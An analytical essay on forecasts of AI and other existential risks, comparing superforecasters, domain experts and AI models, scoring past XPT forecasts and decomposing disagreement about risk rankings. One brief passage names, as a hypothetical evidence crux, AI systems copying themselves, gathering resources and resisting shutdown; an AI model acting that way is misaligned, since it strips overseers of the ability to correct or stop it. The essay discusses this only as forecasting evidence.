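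Treating the models' agreement with the experts as support for the experts would be a mistake unless the models reached their numbers independently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports that each model chooses its own web searches and reads sources before forecasting. Those searches could easily turn up FRI's reports on the XPT and LEAP. The models were probably also trained on text about these studies, so they could repeat the experts' numbers even without a search. If a model finds the experts' figure of 12% and answers 12.3%, the agreement is no evidence that the experts were right.

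The models may also have inherited a selection bias from what people write. Those who worry about AI have published many estimates of the risk, while sceptics often refuse to give a number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, for instance, has said only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity. A model that gives weight to published numbers would draw much more on the views of those who worry.

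The models' forecasts do not seem to be copied from a single source, however. Their median forecast for 2050, 6%, is three times that of LEAP's experts, whose survey was only a few months old. The forecasts also ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, and given the median, the other two must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Models with access to much the same material can evidently produce different forecasts.

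The forecasts may also be unstable. FRI announced an AIRO forecast of 6% for an AI catastrophe by 2050. A column published six weeks later, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), gives the forecast as less than 5%. If both figures are accurate, the forecast fell by at least a sixth within weeks, even though 2050 was more than two decades away. News or a change in the models could have caused this, but so could ordinary variation between runs.

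A simple formula shows why shared sources matter. Suppose the errors of *n* forecasters each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

Averaging four forecasts instead of relying on one reduces the variance of the error by 75% if the forecasters' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), but by only 7.5% if ρ is 0.9. AIRO takes a median instead of an average, but a median cannot remove a shared error either. Nobody has measured ρ for forecasts of catastrophe, since there are no outcomes to compare them with.

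Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner than forecasts of extinction. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, within the year. If both groups underestimate how fast AI will improve, their agreement about the resulting danger is weaker evidence than it looks.

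The case for giving weight to the models' forecasts rests mainly on their results in short-run forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that an AI system matched superforecasters on its benchmark in July 2026. That system combined several models in a specialised process, so the result does not directly apply to AIRO's four models. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, wrote *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) before that result. It says that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data is a great advantage. No comparable data exist for estimating the risk that advanced AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

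FRI could test whether the models' forecasts are independent of published ones. Each model lists the main sources it used, so researchers could see how often it relied on the XPT, LEAP or well-known individual estimates. They could then block those sources and ask again. A large change would show that the models had been relying on published forecasts. If the answers stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret, because the models might have learned the numbers in training.

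## Is there evidence yet on which group is right?

Nobody can score the XPT's forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of its 172 shorter-run questions had answers by mid-2025. These covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. The difference was not statistically significant.

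Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two very simple rules: predicting no change and continuing the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

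The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. This limits what we can learn from the scores about extinction. A no-change rule gives every unprecedented disaster a probability of zero, so it gets a perfect score on disasters every year until one happens. While no disaster happens, people who judge rare dangers well and people who dismiss them can get similar scores.

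### AI and climate technology

Both groups underestimated AI, and superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
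| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

These are likelihood ratios, so someone who initially trusted the two forecasts equally should favour the experts' forecast by odds of 3.7 to 1 after considering the Olympiad result alone.

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. Rapid improvement in large language models drove all four, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it got all four wrong for the same reason. If the four results count as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

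The cost of training AI models fits the same pattern. Superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million. Astral Codex Ten reports a leaked figure of $63 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, less than five months after the tournament ended. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the experts' median as $60 million, which was much closer.

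But the experts also expected a slowdown that didn't come. Hadshar compares the XPT's forecasts with estimates by the research group Epoch. Epoch put the growth in training spending at 34% to 91% a year, while superforecasters put it at 6% to 11% and experts at 6% to 20%. Both forecasting groups were also cautious about algorithmic progress, meaning how much less computing power developers need each year to get the same performance. Epoch's range was a yearly improvement of 1.6 to 4.5 times, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times for superforecasters and 1.4 to 1.7 times for experts.

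On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts.

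In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The AI experts may have understood something about their field that the superforecasters missed. Or specialists may generally be optimistic about the technologies they work on, and AI happened to be the one that advanced quickly. Two fields are too few to tell which explanation is right.

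FRI also tested whether short-run accuracy was linked to beliefs about long-run risk. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. FRI would probably have detected a strong link, but it could have missed a weaker one because a score on a few dozen questions is a noisy measure of skill. The comparison appears to use accuracy across all subjects. Accuracy on AI questions alone might show a different pattern, since the AI experts did better on these questions and gave higher forecasts of AI risk. For now, we can't use participants' short-run accuracy to decide whether to believe 0.38% or 3%.

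### AI progress up to late 2026

Later forecasts also underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of progress with what superforecasters, AI experts, the public and the heads of AI companies had expected. Todd, who writes about AI and belongs to LEAP, FRI's expert panel, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts came closer but still expected less than occurred.

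| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
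| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Problem | Survey of AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster was further off. The December 2024 survey in the last row covered more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. These researchers would normally count as experts, but their forecast was off by almost 28 years.

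The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic about timing. Todd estimates that what they predicted for the next six months usually took six to 18 months. They have commercial reasons to exaggerate, but they also see unreleased models, which superforecasters and most academics do not.

Todd's comparison concentrates on benchmarks and revenue, where progress was fastest, so it is not a random sample of questions. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The cautious forecasters did well on the wider economy, where most correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd also reports possibly overestimating revenue for the leading AI companies, with a forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026.

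Superforecasters do not always expect the slowest AI progress. Good Judgment points out that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. AI matched superforecasters on ForecastBench in July 2026, so all three dates were probably too late. Superforecasters know forecasting best, so once again the people closest to a subject expected the fastest progress in it.

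Even the most bullish forecasters have recently moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development accelerates sharply within a few years. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts in the comparison. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest acceleration as very unexpected. It cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's entire human research staff before 2029. In November 2026, all the members forecast that AI would probably reach this ability in 2027, unless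 people deliberately slowed progress.

### Why fast progress does not confirm a high risk of extinction

For AI to cause extinction, developers must first build a dangerous system, and that system must then kill nearly everyone. The evidence so far covers only how quickly AI is becoming more capable. People who expected rapid progress have earned more trust on that subject.

Even perfect forecasts of AI progress would settle little of the disagreement about extinction. In a survey after the XPT, when both groups assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, the experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was still six times the superforecasters'.

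The benchmarks are a particularly poor test of the disagreement about extinction. Astral Codex Ten quotes the tournament report as finding "little or no separation" between the groups' forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030. Yet the groups gave very different forecasts of extinction, so they must have disagreed about something the scores do not measure.

Faster progress may still be a reason to worry more, because earlier AGI leaves less time to make it safe. Astral Codex Ten mentions this argument but doubts that people who put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.4% reason this way. The few XPT forecasters FRI went back to in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, mostly kept their forecasts. By contrast, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between summer 2022 and July 2023.

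The experts on FRI's 2026 panel also thought an AI catastrophe would be much more likely if progress to 2030 is rapid. By their reasoning, the past two years should have raised everyone's estimates. But the link between speed and danger is itself an untested forecast, and some participants in FRI's 2023 project thought very rapid economic growth from AI would be a reassuring sign.

A more general argument for the experts is that people who were right about AI's progress probably understand AI better, so their views on its dangers deserve more trust. This is somewhat persuasive, because a person who thought language models would soon stop improving misunderstood the technology and may have relied on that misunderstanding when judging the risk. The argument is weaker for questions that do not depend on AI research, such as how armies would respond to an AI system or whether isolated communities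 would survive.

### Forecasts over decades

Very few people have tried to score forecasts that look as far as 25 years ahead. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives vague wording as one reason, since later readers often can't tell whether a vaguely worded forecast came true. Open Philanthropy commissioned a study of long-range forecasts but found its results hard to learn from.

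Tetlock had better data left over from the research for *Expert Political Judgment*. Thirteen forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated the chance of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last deadline passed in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored their forecasts of whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and whether particular borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. It compared specialists, defined as people who had worked professionally on the subject, with well-educated generalists.

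| | Nuclear proliferation | Border changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the change happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Specialists' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Specialists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Generalists' forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 45% | 27% |

Tetlock and colleagues used Brier scores to compare the accuracy of specialists' and generalists' forecasts. The specialists on nuclear proliferation clearly beat the generalists, and they also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of change. The specialists on borders had no advantage over the generalists. As the deadlines moved further away, errors about borders grew about two and a half times as fast as errors about proliferation.

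Specialists and generalists both overestimated how many countries would get nuclear weapons, but the specialists overestimated it less, and their confident warnings were wrong half as often. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues had suspected the opposite, that specialists would exaggerate the dangers they studied, since alarm makes a field look important. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they write that their results undercut the common belief that specialists struggle to beat well-informed generalists.

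This gives some support to the XPT's experts, because it shows that specialist knowledge can improve forecasts over decades. But the generalists in the study were not superforecasters, and no one has compared superforecasters with specialists over 25 years. It is also unclear which subject AI extinction resembles more. Specialists on proliferation could study which countries had reactors, enrichment plants and a reason to want a weapon, and they had seen several countries succeed or give up. AI researchers know a great deal about the technology but have no past cases of AI systems turning on humanity to study.

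The study has other weaknesses, which Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Answers came in steps of ten percentage points, so anyone who thought an event had a 2% chance had to round down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero. The study therefore can't show who can distinguish 3% from 0.38%. A commentary on it, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, calls the forecasts medium-term, and the XPT's forecasts for 2100 extend three times as far ahead.

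In 1997, participants also forecast whether anyone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The proliferation specialists gave an average probability of 5% for the next ten years and 11% for the next 25, while the generalists gave 13% and 18%. Unlike in the XPT, the specialists were the less worried group. They scored better because nobody used a nuclear weapon.

Tetlock and colleagues then calculated what would have happened to those scores if a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007. The specialists would have had an average score of 0.85, against 0.73 for the generalists. The ranking depends on whether one event happened, so it is weak evidence of which group judged the risk better. Similarly, superforecasters in the XPT gave lower forecasts than experts for almost every disaster, so they will tend to score better in any period without disasters, even if their estimates are much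 too low.

Researchers can at least check whether forecasts for different dates are consistent, since a constant annual risk implies a particular risk for any longer period. Tetlock and colleagues found that people usually raised their forecasts too little for longer periods, and that the proliferation specialists came closest to the implied figures.

Both groups' nuclear forecasts in the XPT pass this check fairly well, so it does not favour either group. Superforecasters gave a nuclear catastrophe a 0.5% chance by 2030, then about eight years away. At a constant rate, that implies 4.8% over 78 years, and their median for 2100 was 4%. The experts' 1% by 2030 implies 9.3%, and they gave 8%. The same check is not possible for AI, because both groups expected the danger to grow as the technology improved.

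### Do people who predict others well give lower estimates?

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored yet, so the Forecasting Research Institute also used a substitute measure, intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts other people's forecasts. Participants who did well on this measure gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

The effect was large among AI experts. The top-scoring fifth gave a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all AI experts and 2.13% for all superforecasters. Their median for human extinction caused by AI by 2050 was 0.08%, compared with 1.1% for all AI experts. On these questions, the experts who best understood what other people thought gave forecasts close to a typical superforecaster's.

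Superforecasters scored higher than experts on intersubjective accuracy, which measures how well people predict others' forecasts. If this skill is a sign of good judgment, their higher scores are evidence for the lower estimates of extinction risk. One reason to doubt this is that their advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, perhaps because they knew one another.

The link between high scores and low estimates could also arise because people tend to expect others to share their views. Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. Suppose a scoring rule measures errors in percentage points and the experts' true median is 3%. A worried participant who guesses 20% is wrong by 17 points. A sceptic who guesses 0.1% is wrong by only 2.9 points, even though the sceptic's guess is too low by a factor of 30 and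 the worried participant's is too high by a factor of less than 7. Under such a rule, sceptics would get better scores even if they were no better at judging what other people believe.

The people who did best on the 38 resolved questions did not give lower estimates of the risks. They should have if people who predict others' forecasts well are better forecasters in general, and better forecasters give lower estimates. Two modest correlations can both exist without producing a third, so these findings are consistent. But accuracy on the resolved questions is the only measure that uses real outcomes, and it doesn't support the lower estimates, so intersubjective accuracy should count for little until FRI can compare it with more outcomes.

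### What survival to 2100 would show

Suppose that AI has not caused human extinction by 2100. Someone might conclude that the superforecasters were right to put the risk at 0.38% and the experts wrong to put it at 3%. But both groups thought survival was very likely. The superforecasters gave it a probability of 99.62% and the experts 97%, so the ratio is

0.9962 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03

Humanity's survival would favour the superforecasters by only 1.03 to 1, so a person who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts would end up 50.7% confident in the superforecasters'. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the calculation, and adds that everyone in the tournament was smart enough to know it.

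To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecast, an observer would need to see about 112 independent histories, all facing the same risk and all ending in survival:

(0.9962 / 0.97)¹¹² ≈ 20

Forecasters can't build a track record on extinction as they can on elections, because there is only one history to observe. If AI did cause extinction, that would favour the experts' forecast of 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38% by about 8 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use the evidence. Karger, FRI's research director, told Rodriguez and Harris that researchers do not yet know how to elicit reliable forecasts of such unlikely events, and that the XPT's numbers could be too high or too low.

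### What intermediate events could show

Less extreme events can be more informative, because people survive them and the groups sometimes gave them quite different probabilities. The next table applies the same calculation to several outcomes. The fourth column shows how strongly each event would favour the experts' 2022 forecast if it happened, and the last column shows how strongly it would favour the superforecasters' forecast if it didn't.

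| Event | Superforecasters | Experts | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9 to 1 | 1.09 to 1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 to 1 | 1.003 to 1 |
| Nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people in one event by 2030 | 4% | 4.5% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.005 to 1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 6.8 to 1 | 1.04 to 1 |
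| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |

In every row, the event would be stronger evidence than its absence. One event could add a lot of credibility to the group with the higher forecast, while the group with the lower forecast gains only a little from each year without one. The four years since the tournament are therefore almost no evidence that the superforecasters are right, and a decade without such an event would be only slightly more.

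Of the XPT questions that resolve in 2030, the one about Bostrom may produce the strongest evidence. If Bostrom says yes, that will count heavily against superforecasters' 2022 predictions, but less against superforecasters today, who have since shortened their timelines. Either answer will mainly test expectations about how fast AI develops.

Some of the other 2030 questions come closer to measuring AI's effect on the world. They cover the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, the contribution of software and information services to the US economy, and spending on computing research. If AI did most office work by 2030 and employment fell sharply, sceptics who thought people would long remain essential would have to reconsider. If AI passed every test of ability but employment hardly changed, that would support their view that powerful technology takes a long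 time to displace people. The results on global temperature, carbon capture, hydrogen, and solar and wind power will show whether the climate experts were wrong about progress or only expected it too soon.

On other 2030 questions, the groups' forecasts were too similar for any outcome to show which was more accurate. For instance, both expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Their forecasts of smaller AI disasters were also close. Superforecasters in FRI's 2026 survey thought such a disaster slightly more likely than experts did, so if one happened, it would favour the superforecasters by only 1.1 to 1.

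An event is informative only if the groups disagree about how likely it is and it is clearly connected to extinction. An independent finding that AI systems can copy themselves, gather resources and resist being shut down would meet both conditions better than another benchmark record, which is partly why it was the best crux for so many pairs in the 2023 project. It would show that one of the abilities needed for a takeover exists, though not that any system would use it to kill people.

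The 2030 answers will also let FRI repeat its comparison between accuracy and views on extinction. That will be a better test than the 38 questions already resolved, because the forecasts look further ahead and AI will have had more time to affect the economy. If the most accurate participants gave much higher or lower extinction risks than the rest, it will be reasonable to move towards their estimates. How far to move will depend on whether skill at forecasting eight years ahead carries over to forecasting 78 years ahead, which no study has tested.

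## What does the gap do to comparisons between risks?

A foundation dividing a fixed budget between reducing the risks from AI and from nuclear war needs to know how the two risks compare, but it may not need to know whether the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38% or 3%. Two forecasters can agree on how the risks compare while completely disagreeing about how much danger humanity is in.

Suppose Mara puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1% from AI, 0.2% from nuclear war and 0.1% from engineered pathogens. Tom's estimates are 10%, 2% and 1%. Each is ten times Mara's, but they both rank the risks in the same order and would divide a budget in much the same way. Lena's estimates are 1%, 0.2% and 2%. She agrees with Mara on AI and nuclear war, but ranks pathogens as the largest risk, while Mara ranks them as the smallest.

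### Level, risk and remainder

A sum on a logarithmic scale separates these two kinds of disagreement. If *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that forecaster *i* gives to risk *j*, then

log *p*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

Here *a*ᵢ is the forecaster's general level of worry, *b*ⱼ is the forecasters' average view of the risk's size, and *e*ᵢⱼ is a remainder. The remainder is positive when someone worries about a particular risk more than their general level would predict. Remainders average zero for each forecaster and for each risk. Tom and Mara differ only in *a*, while Lena and Mara also differ in their remainders.

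Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein make a similar distinction in their work on inconsistent judgments. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, they use "level noise" for differences in people's average answers, as when some judges give longer sentences than others, and "pattern noise" for variation in how people respond to specific cases. They also describe "occasion noise", where the same person answers differently on different days.

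When one forecaster compares two risks, *j* and *k*, the general level cancels:

log (*p*ᵢⱼ / *p*ᵢₖ) = (*b*ⱼ − *b*ₖ) + (*e*ᵢⱼ − *e*ᵢₖ)

If the experts in the XPT had estimated every risk to be higher than the superforecasters did by the same factor, the ratios between risks would be the same for both groups. Any difference in the ratios has to come from the remainders, the part of the gap on each risk that a constant factor doesn't explain.

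### Extinction by 2100

The two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 give these ratios:

| Comparison | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI to nuclear war | 5.1 to 1 | 5.5 to 1 |
| AI to engineered pathogens | 38 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Nuclear war to engineered pathogens | 7.4 to 1 | 1 to 1.8 |

The groups agree almost perfectly on how the risk of extinction from AI compares with the risk from nuclear war, although the experts' figures for both are more than seven times as high. They disagree about whether nuclear war or engineered pathogens pose the greater risk. Superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as pathogens to end humanity, while the experts' figure for pathogens was nearly twice their figure for nuclear war.

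The next table splits the gap between the groups on each risk into a common factor and a factor specific to that risk. The common factor is the geometric mean of the three gaps, and it measures how far apart the groups' estimates are in general.

| Risk | Gap for extinction | Common × specific | Gap for catastrophe | Common × specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.9 | 18 × 0.44 | 5.6 | 3.5 × 1.6 |
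| Nuclear war | 7.4 | 18 × 0.41 | 2 | 3.5 × 0.57 |
| Engineered pathogens | 100 | 18 × 5.5 | 3.8 | 3.5 × 1.1 |

Most of the disagreement about extinction is over the overall level of risk. A factor common to all the risks accounts for 85% of the sum of the squared logarithms of the gaps. The other 15% is still enough to reverse the order of two risks.

The common factor of 18 is misleading, however, because the gap for engineered pathogens inflates it and no single risk has a gap close to 18. If natural pathogens replace engineered ones, the gaps are 7.9, 7.4 and 5.6, all within 20% of 7. The experts therefore seem to have given probabilities about seven times as high as the superforecasters' for every risk except engineered pathogens. Had the gap for engineered pathogens also been sevenfold, the experts' median would have been 0.07%, and they would have ranked the three main risks exactly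 as the superforecasters did. The experts' actual median for engineered pathogens comes from a survey that seven biorisk experts completed.

### Catastrophe, and earlier dates

Superforecasters and domain experts disagree about whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100. Superforecasters put the risk from nuclear war at 4% and the risk from AI at 2.13%, a ratio of 1.9 to 1. The experts considered AI the larger risk, with a median of 12% compared with 8% for nuclear war, or 1.5 times as likely.

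Superforecasters and biorisk experts also disagree about whether natural or engineered pathogens are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Superforecasters gave natural pathogens a slightly higher chance (1% against 0.8%), while biorisk experts thought engineered pathogens were 3.5 times as likely as natural ones.

Superforecasters rank nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe, but AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction. Their medians imply that an AI catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely as a nuclear one to kill almost everyone. Astral Codex Ten suggests that participants may have ranked AI highest for extinction because it could deliberately hunt down survivors. Comparing the size of two risks therefore requires specifying how many deaths are meant.

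The date matters as much. This table divides the AI median by the nuclear median, so a number below 1 means that nuclear war ranks as the greater risk.

| AI relative to nuclear war | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.1 | 3 | 5.1 |
| Extinction, domain experts | 1 | 9.2 | 5.5 |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| Catastrophe, domain experts | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

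Superforecasters and domain experts agree on the ratio of AI to nuclear extinction risk only for 2100. Their ratios differ by a factor of ten for 2030 and a factor of three for 2050. Given those differences, it would be rash to treat the 5 to 1 ratio for 2100 as something two very different groups discovered independently.

According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave AI a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction by 2030, lower than the 0.0004% they gave natural causes other than disease, such as asteroids. For extinction by 2100, their estimate for AI was 88 times the one for those natural causes. Superforecasters and domain experts both ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe by 2030, so someone planning for the rest of the 2020s would have put those two risks in the same order using either group's forecasts.

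### Different risks, different raters

All the superforecasters' figures for AI and nuclear war come from the same 88 people. The experts' figures do not, because each profession supplied the figures for its own subject. That seems sensible, but the general level then no longer cancels. If forecaster *i* rates risk *j* and forecaster *h* rates risk *k*, the comparison becomes

log (*p*ᵢⱼ / *p*ₕₖ) = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ₕ) + (*b*ⱼ − *b*ₖ) + (*e*ᵢⱼ − *e*ₕₖ)

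The first term on the right is the difference between two groups of people, not between the dangers. A ranking built this way can put pathogens above nuclear war either because pathogens are more dangerous or because the people who study them are more easily alarmed than the people who study nuclear war.

If Mara is the nuclear specialist and Tom the pathogen specialist, the combined table shows 0.2% for nuclear war and 1% for pathogens. Pathogens then appear five times as dangerous as nuclear war, although both Mara and Tom believe nuclear war is twice as dangerous as pathogens.

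Experts in other fields also answered the XPT's nuclear questions, and their answers show that this problem is real. Their median for nuclear extinction was 0.19%, about a third of the nuclear specialists'. AI specialists probably made up more than half of this group. If their own median was close to 0.19%, they thought AI was about 16 times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The experts' ratio of 5.5 to 1, which is close to the superforecasters', would then have come from dividing the AI specialists' median for AI by the nuclear specialists' median for nuclear war.

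The choice of expert matters less for catastrophe. Every group of experts put the risk of a nuclear catastrophe at 7% or 8%, so AI, at 12%, ranks higher whichever group's nuclear figure is used. Superforecasters ranked the two in the opposite order, and this difference is therefore less likely to come from using different experts for each risk.

The pathogen figures are more vulnerable to selection bias. When a reader asked whether the XPT had attracted biorisk experts who worried more than most, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that it probably had, and that it expected its experts to be more concerned than, for example, people attending the Global Health Security Conference. The institute recruited AI specialists through some of the same channels, so their figures may be biased in the same way, but the bias would cancel out in comparisons between risks only if it were equally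 strong in every field.

### Did every group put biological risk last?

Williams writes that every group in the XPT thought biological risk, which here includes natural pathogens, was the least likely of the three human-made dangers to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The groups were superforecasters, all the experts taken together, domain experts, experts from other fields, and generalists.

In the published medians, superforecasters' total for pathogens was 0.012%, lower than their 0.074% for nuclear war and 0.38% for AI. The order of pathogens and nuclear war seems to be reversed among domain experts, because the biorisk experts' total was 1.01% and the nuclear specialists' median was 0.55%.

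Both can be true if Williams is comparing groups that rated all three dangers themselves. The experts taken together certainly did, since the same pool of people answered about AI, nuclear war and pathogens. When the same people rate every danger, the experts rank them in the same order as the superforecasters do, and the reversal disappears.

If the statement also holds for the biorisk experts as a group, their median for nuclear extinction must have been above 1.01%, nearly twice what nuclear specialists gave. This would be consistent with biorisk experts giving higher estimates in general. Alternatively, the statement may be mistaken about domain experts' views on extinction. It is correct about their views on catastrophe, even when each profession rates its own subject, with estimates of about 3.9% for pathogens, 8% for nuclear war and 12% for AI.

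Using the same raters for every risk means relying partly on people who don't specialize in it. Most of the experts in the combined group had no special knowledge of pathogens, so they may have ranked biological risk low out of ignorance. Someone who thinks biorisk experts know something about pathogens that AI researchers don't will prefer the biorisk experts' figure, but then has to correct for how worried those experts are in general. They can do this by comparing the professions on a question they have all answered. For example, if biorisk experts' forecasts of nuclear war, asteroids and AI were all twice as high as other experts' forecasts, one could halve their pathogen forecast before ranking it.

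Later studies make the problem worse, because each asked a separate panel about a single danger. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or about 6% over 20 years at a constant rate. The nuclear experts in the survey with the Open Nuclear Network gave a 5% chance of 10 million deaths by 2045. These two figures can't be compared directly, because the nuclear question required a hundred times as many deaths and went to different people.

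### Small groups and wide spreads

Some of the experts' ratios could easily be accidents of who took part. For roughly bell-shaped data, the standard error of a median is about 1.25 times the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. AI specialists' forecasts of extinction were spread over about three orders of magnitude, apart from two very low answers, which suggests a standard deviation of about one order of magnitude. If nuclear and biorisk specialists varied by the same amount, the standard errors can be combined as follows:

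1.25 × √(1/7 + 1/13) ≈ 0.59 orders of magnitude

That is a factor of about 3.9. Among specialists, the median for pathogens is only 1.8 times the median for nuclear war, so a second sample of seven biorisk experts and 13 nuclear experts could easily reverse the order.

The experts' ratio between AI and nuclear extinction is only a little more certain. With 29 AI specialists and 13 nuclear specialists, the same calculation gives a standard error of a factor of 2.6 and a 95% range of about 0.8 to 36. For catastrophe, the experts' figure for AI was only 1.5 times their figure for nuclear war. Even if the answers varied half as much on a logarithmic scale, the standard error would be larger than that, at a factor of 1.6.

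The superforecasters' rankings aren't stable either, despite their larger numbers. Their median forecast for extinction from engineered pathogens fell roughly tenfold between the first survey and the last, so it must have started near 0.1%. If their nuclear forecast started close to its final 0.074%, then at the beginning of summer 2022 they thought the two dangers were about equally likely to end humanity. Some of the change may be what Kahneman and colleagues call occasion noise.

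The pathogen figures also come from the survey after the tournament, which some participants skipped. Among those who answered, the median forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. Leaving out the people who did not reply is alone enough to lower the ratio of AI risk to engineered-pathogen risk from 38 to about 23 for superforecasters, and from 3 to 2 for experts.

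A group's medians can even rank two risks in an order that most of its members reject. Suppose three people put AI at 1%, 5% and 6%, and nuclear war at 2%, 6% and 0.1%, respectively. The medians are 5% for AI and 2% for nuclear war, but two of the three people think nuclear war is more likely. The XPT's individual forecasts are public, so researchers could count how many participants ranked each risk first, which would test agreement much better than comparing medians.

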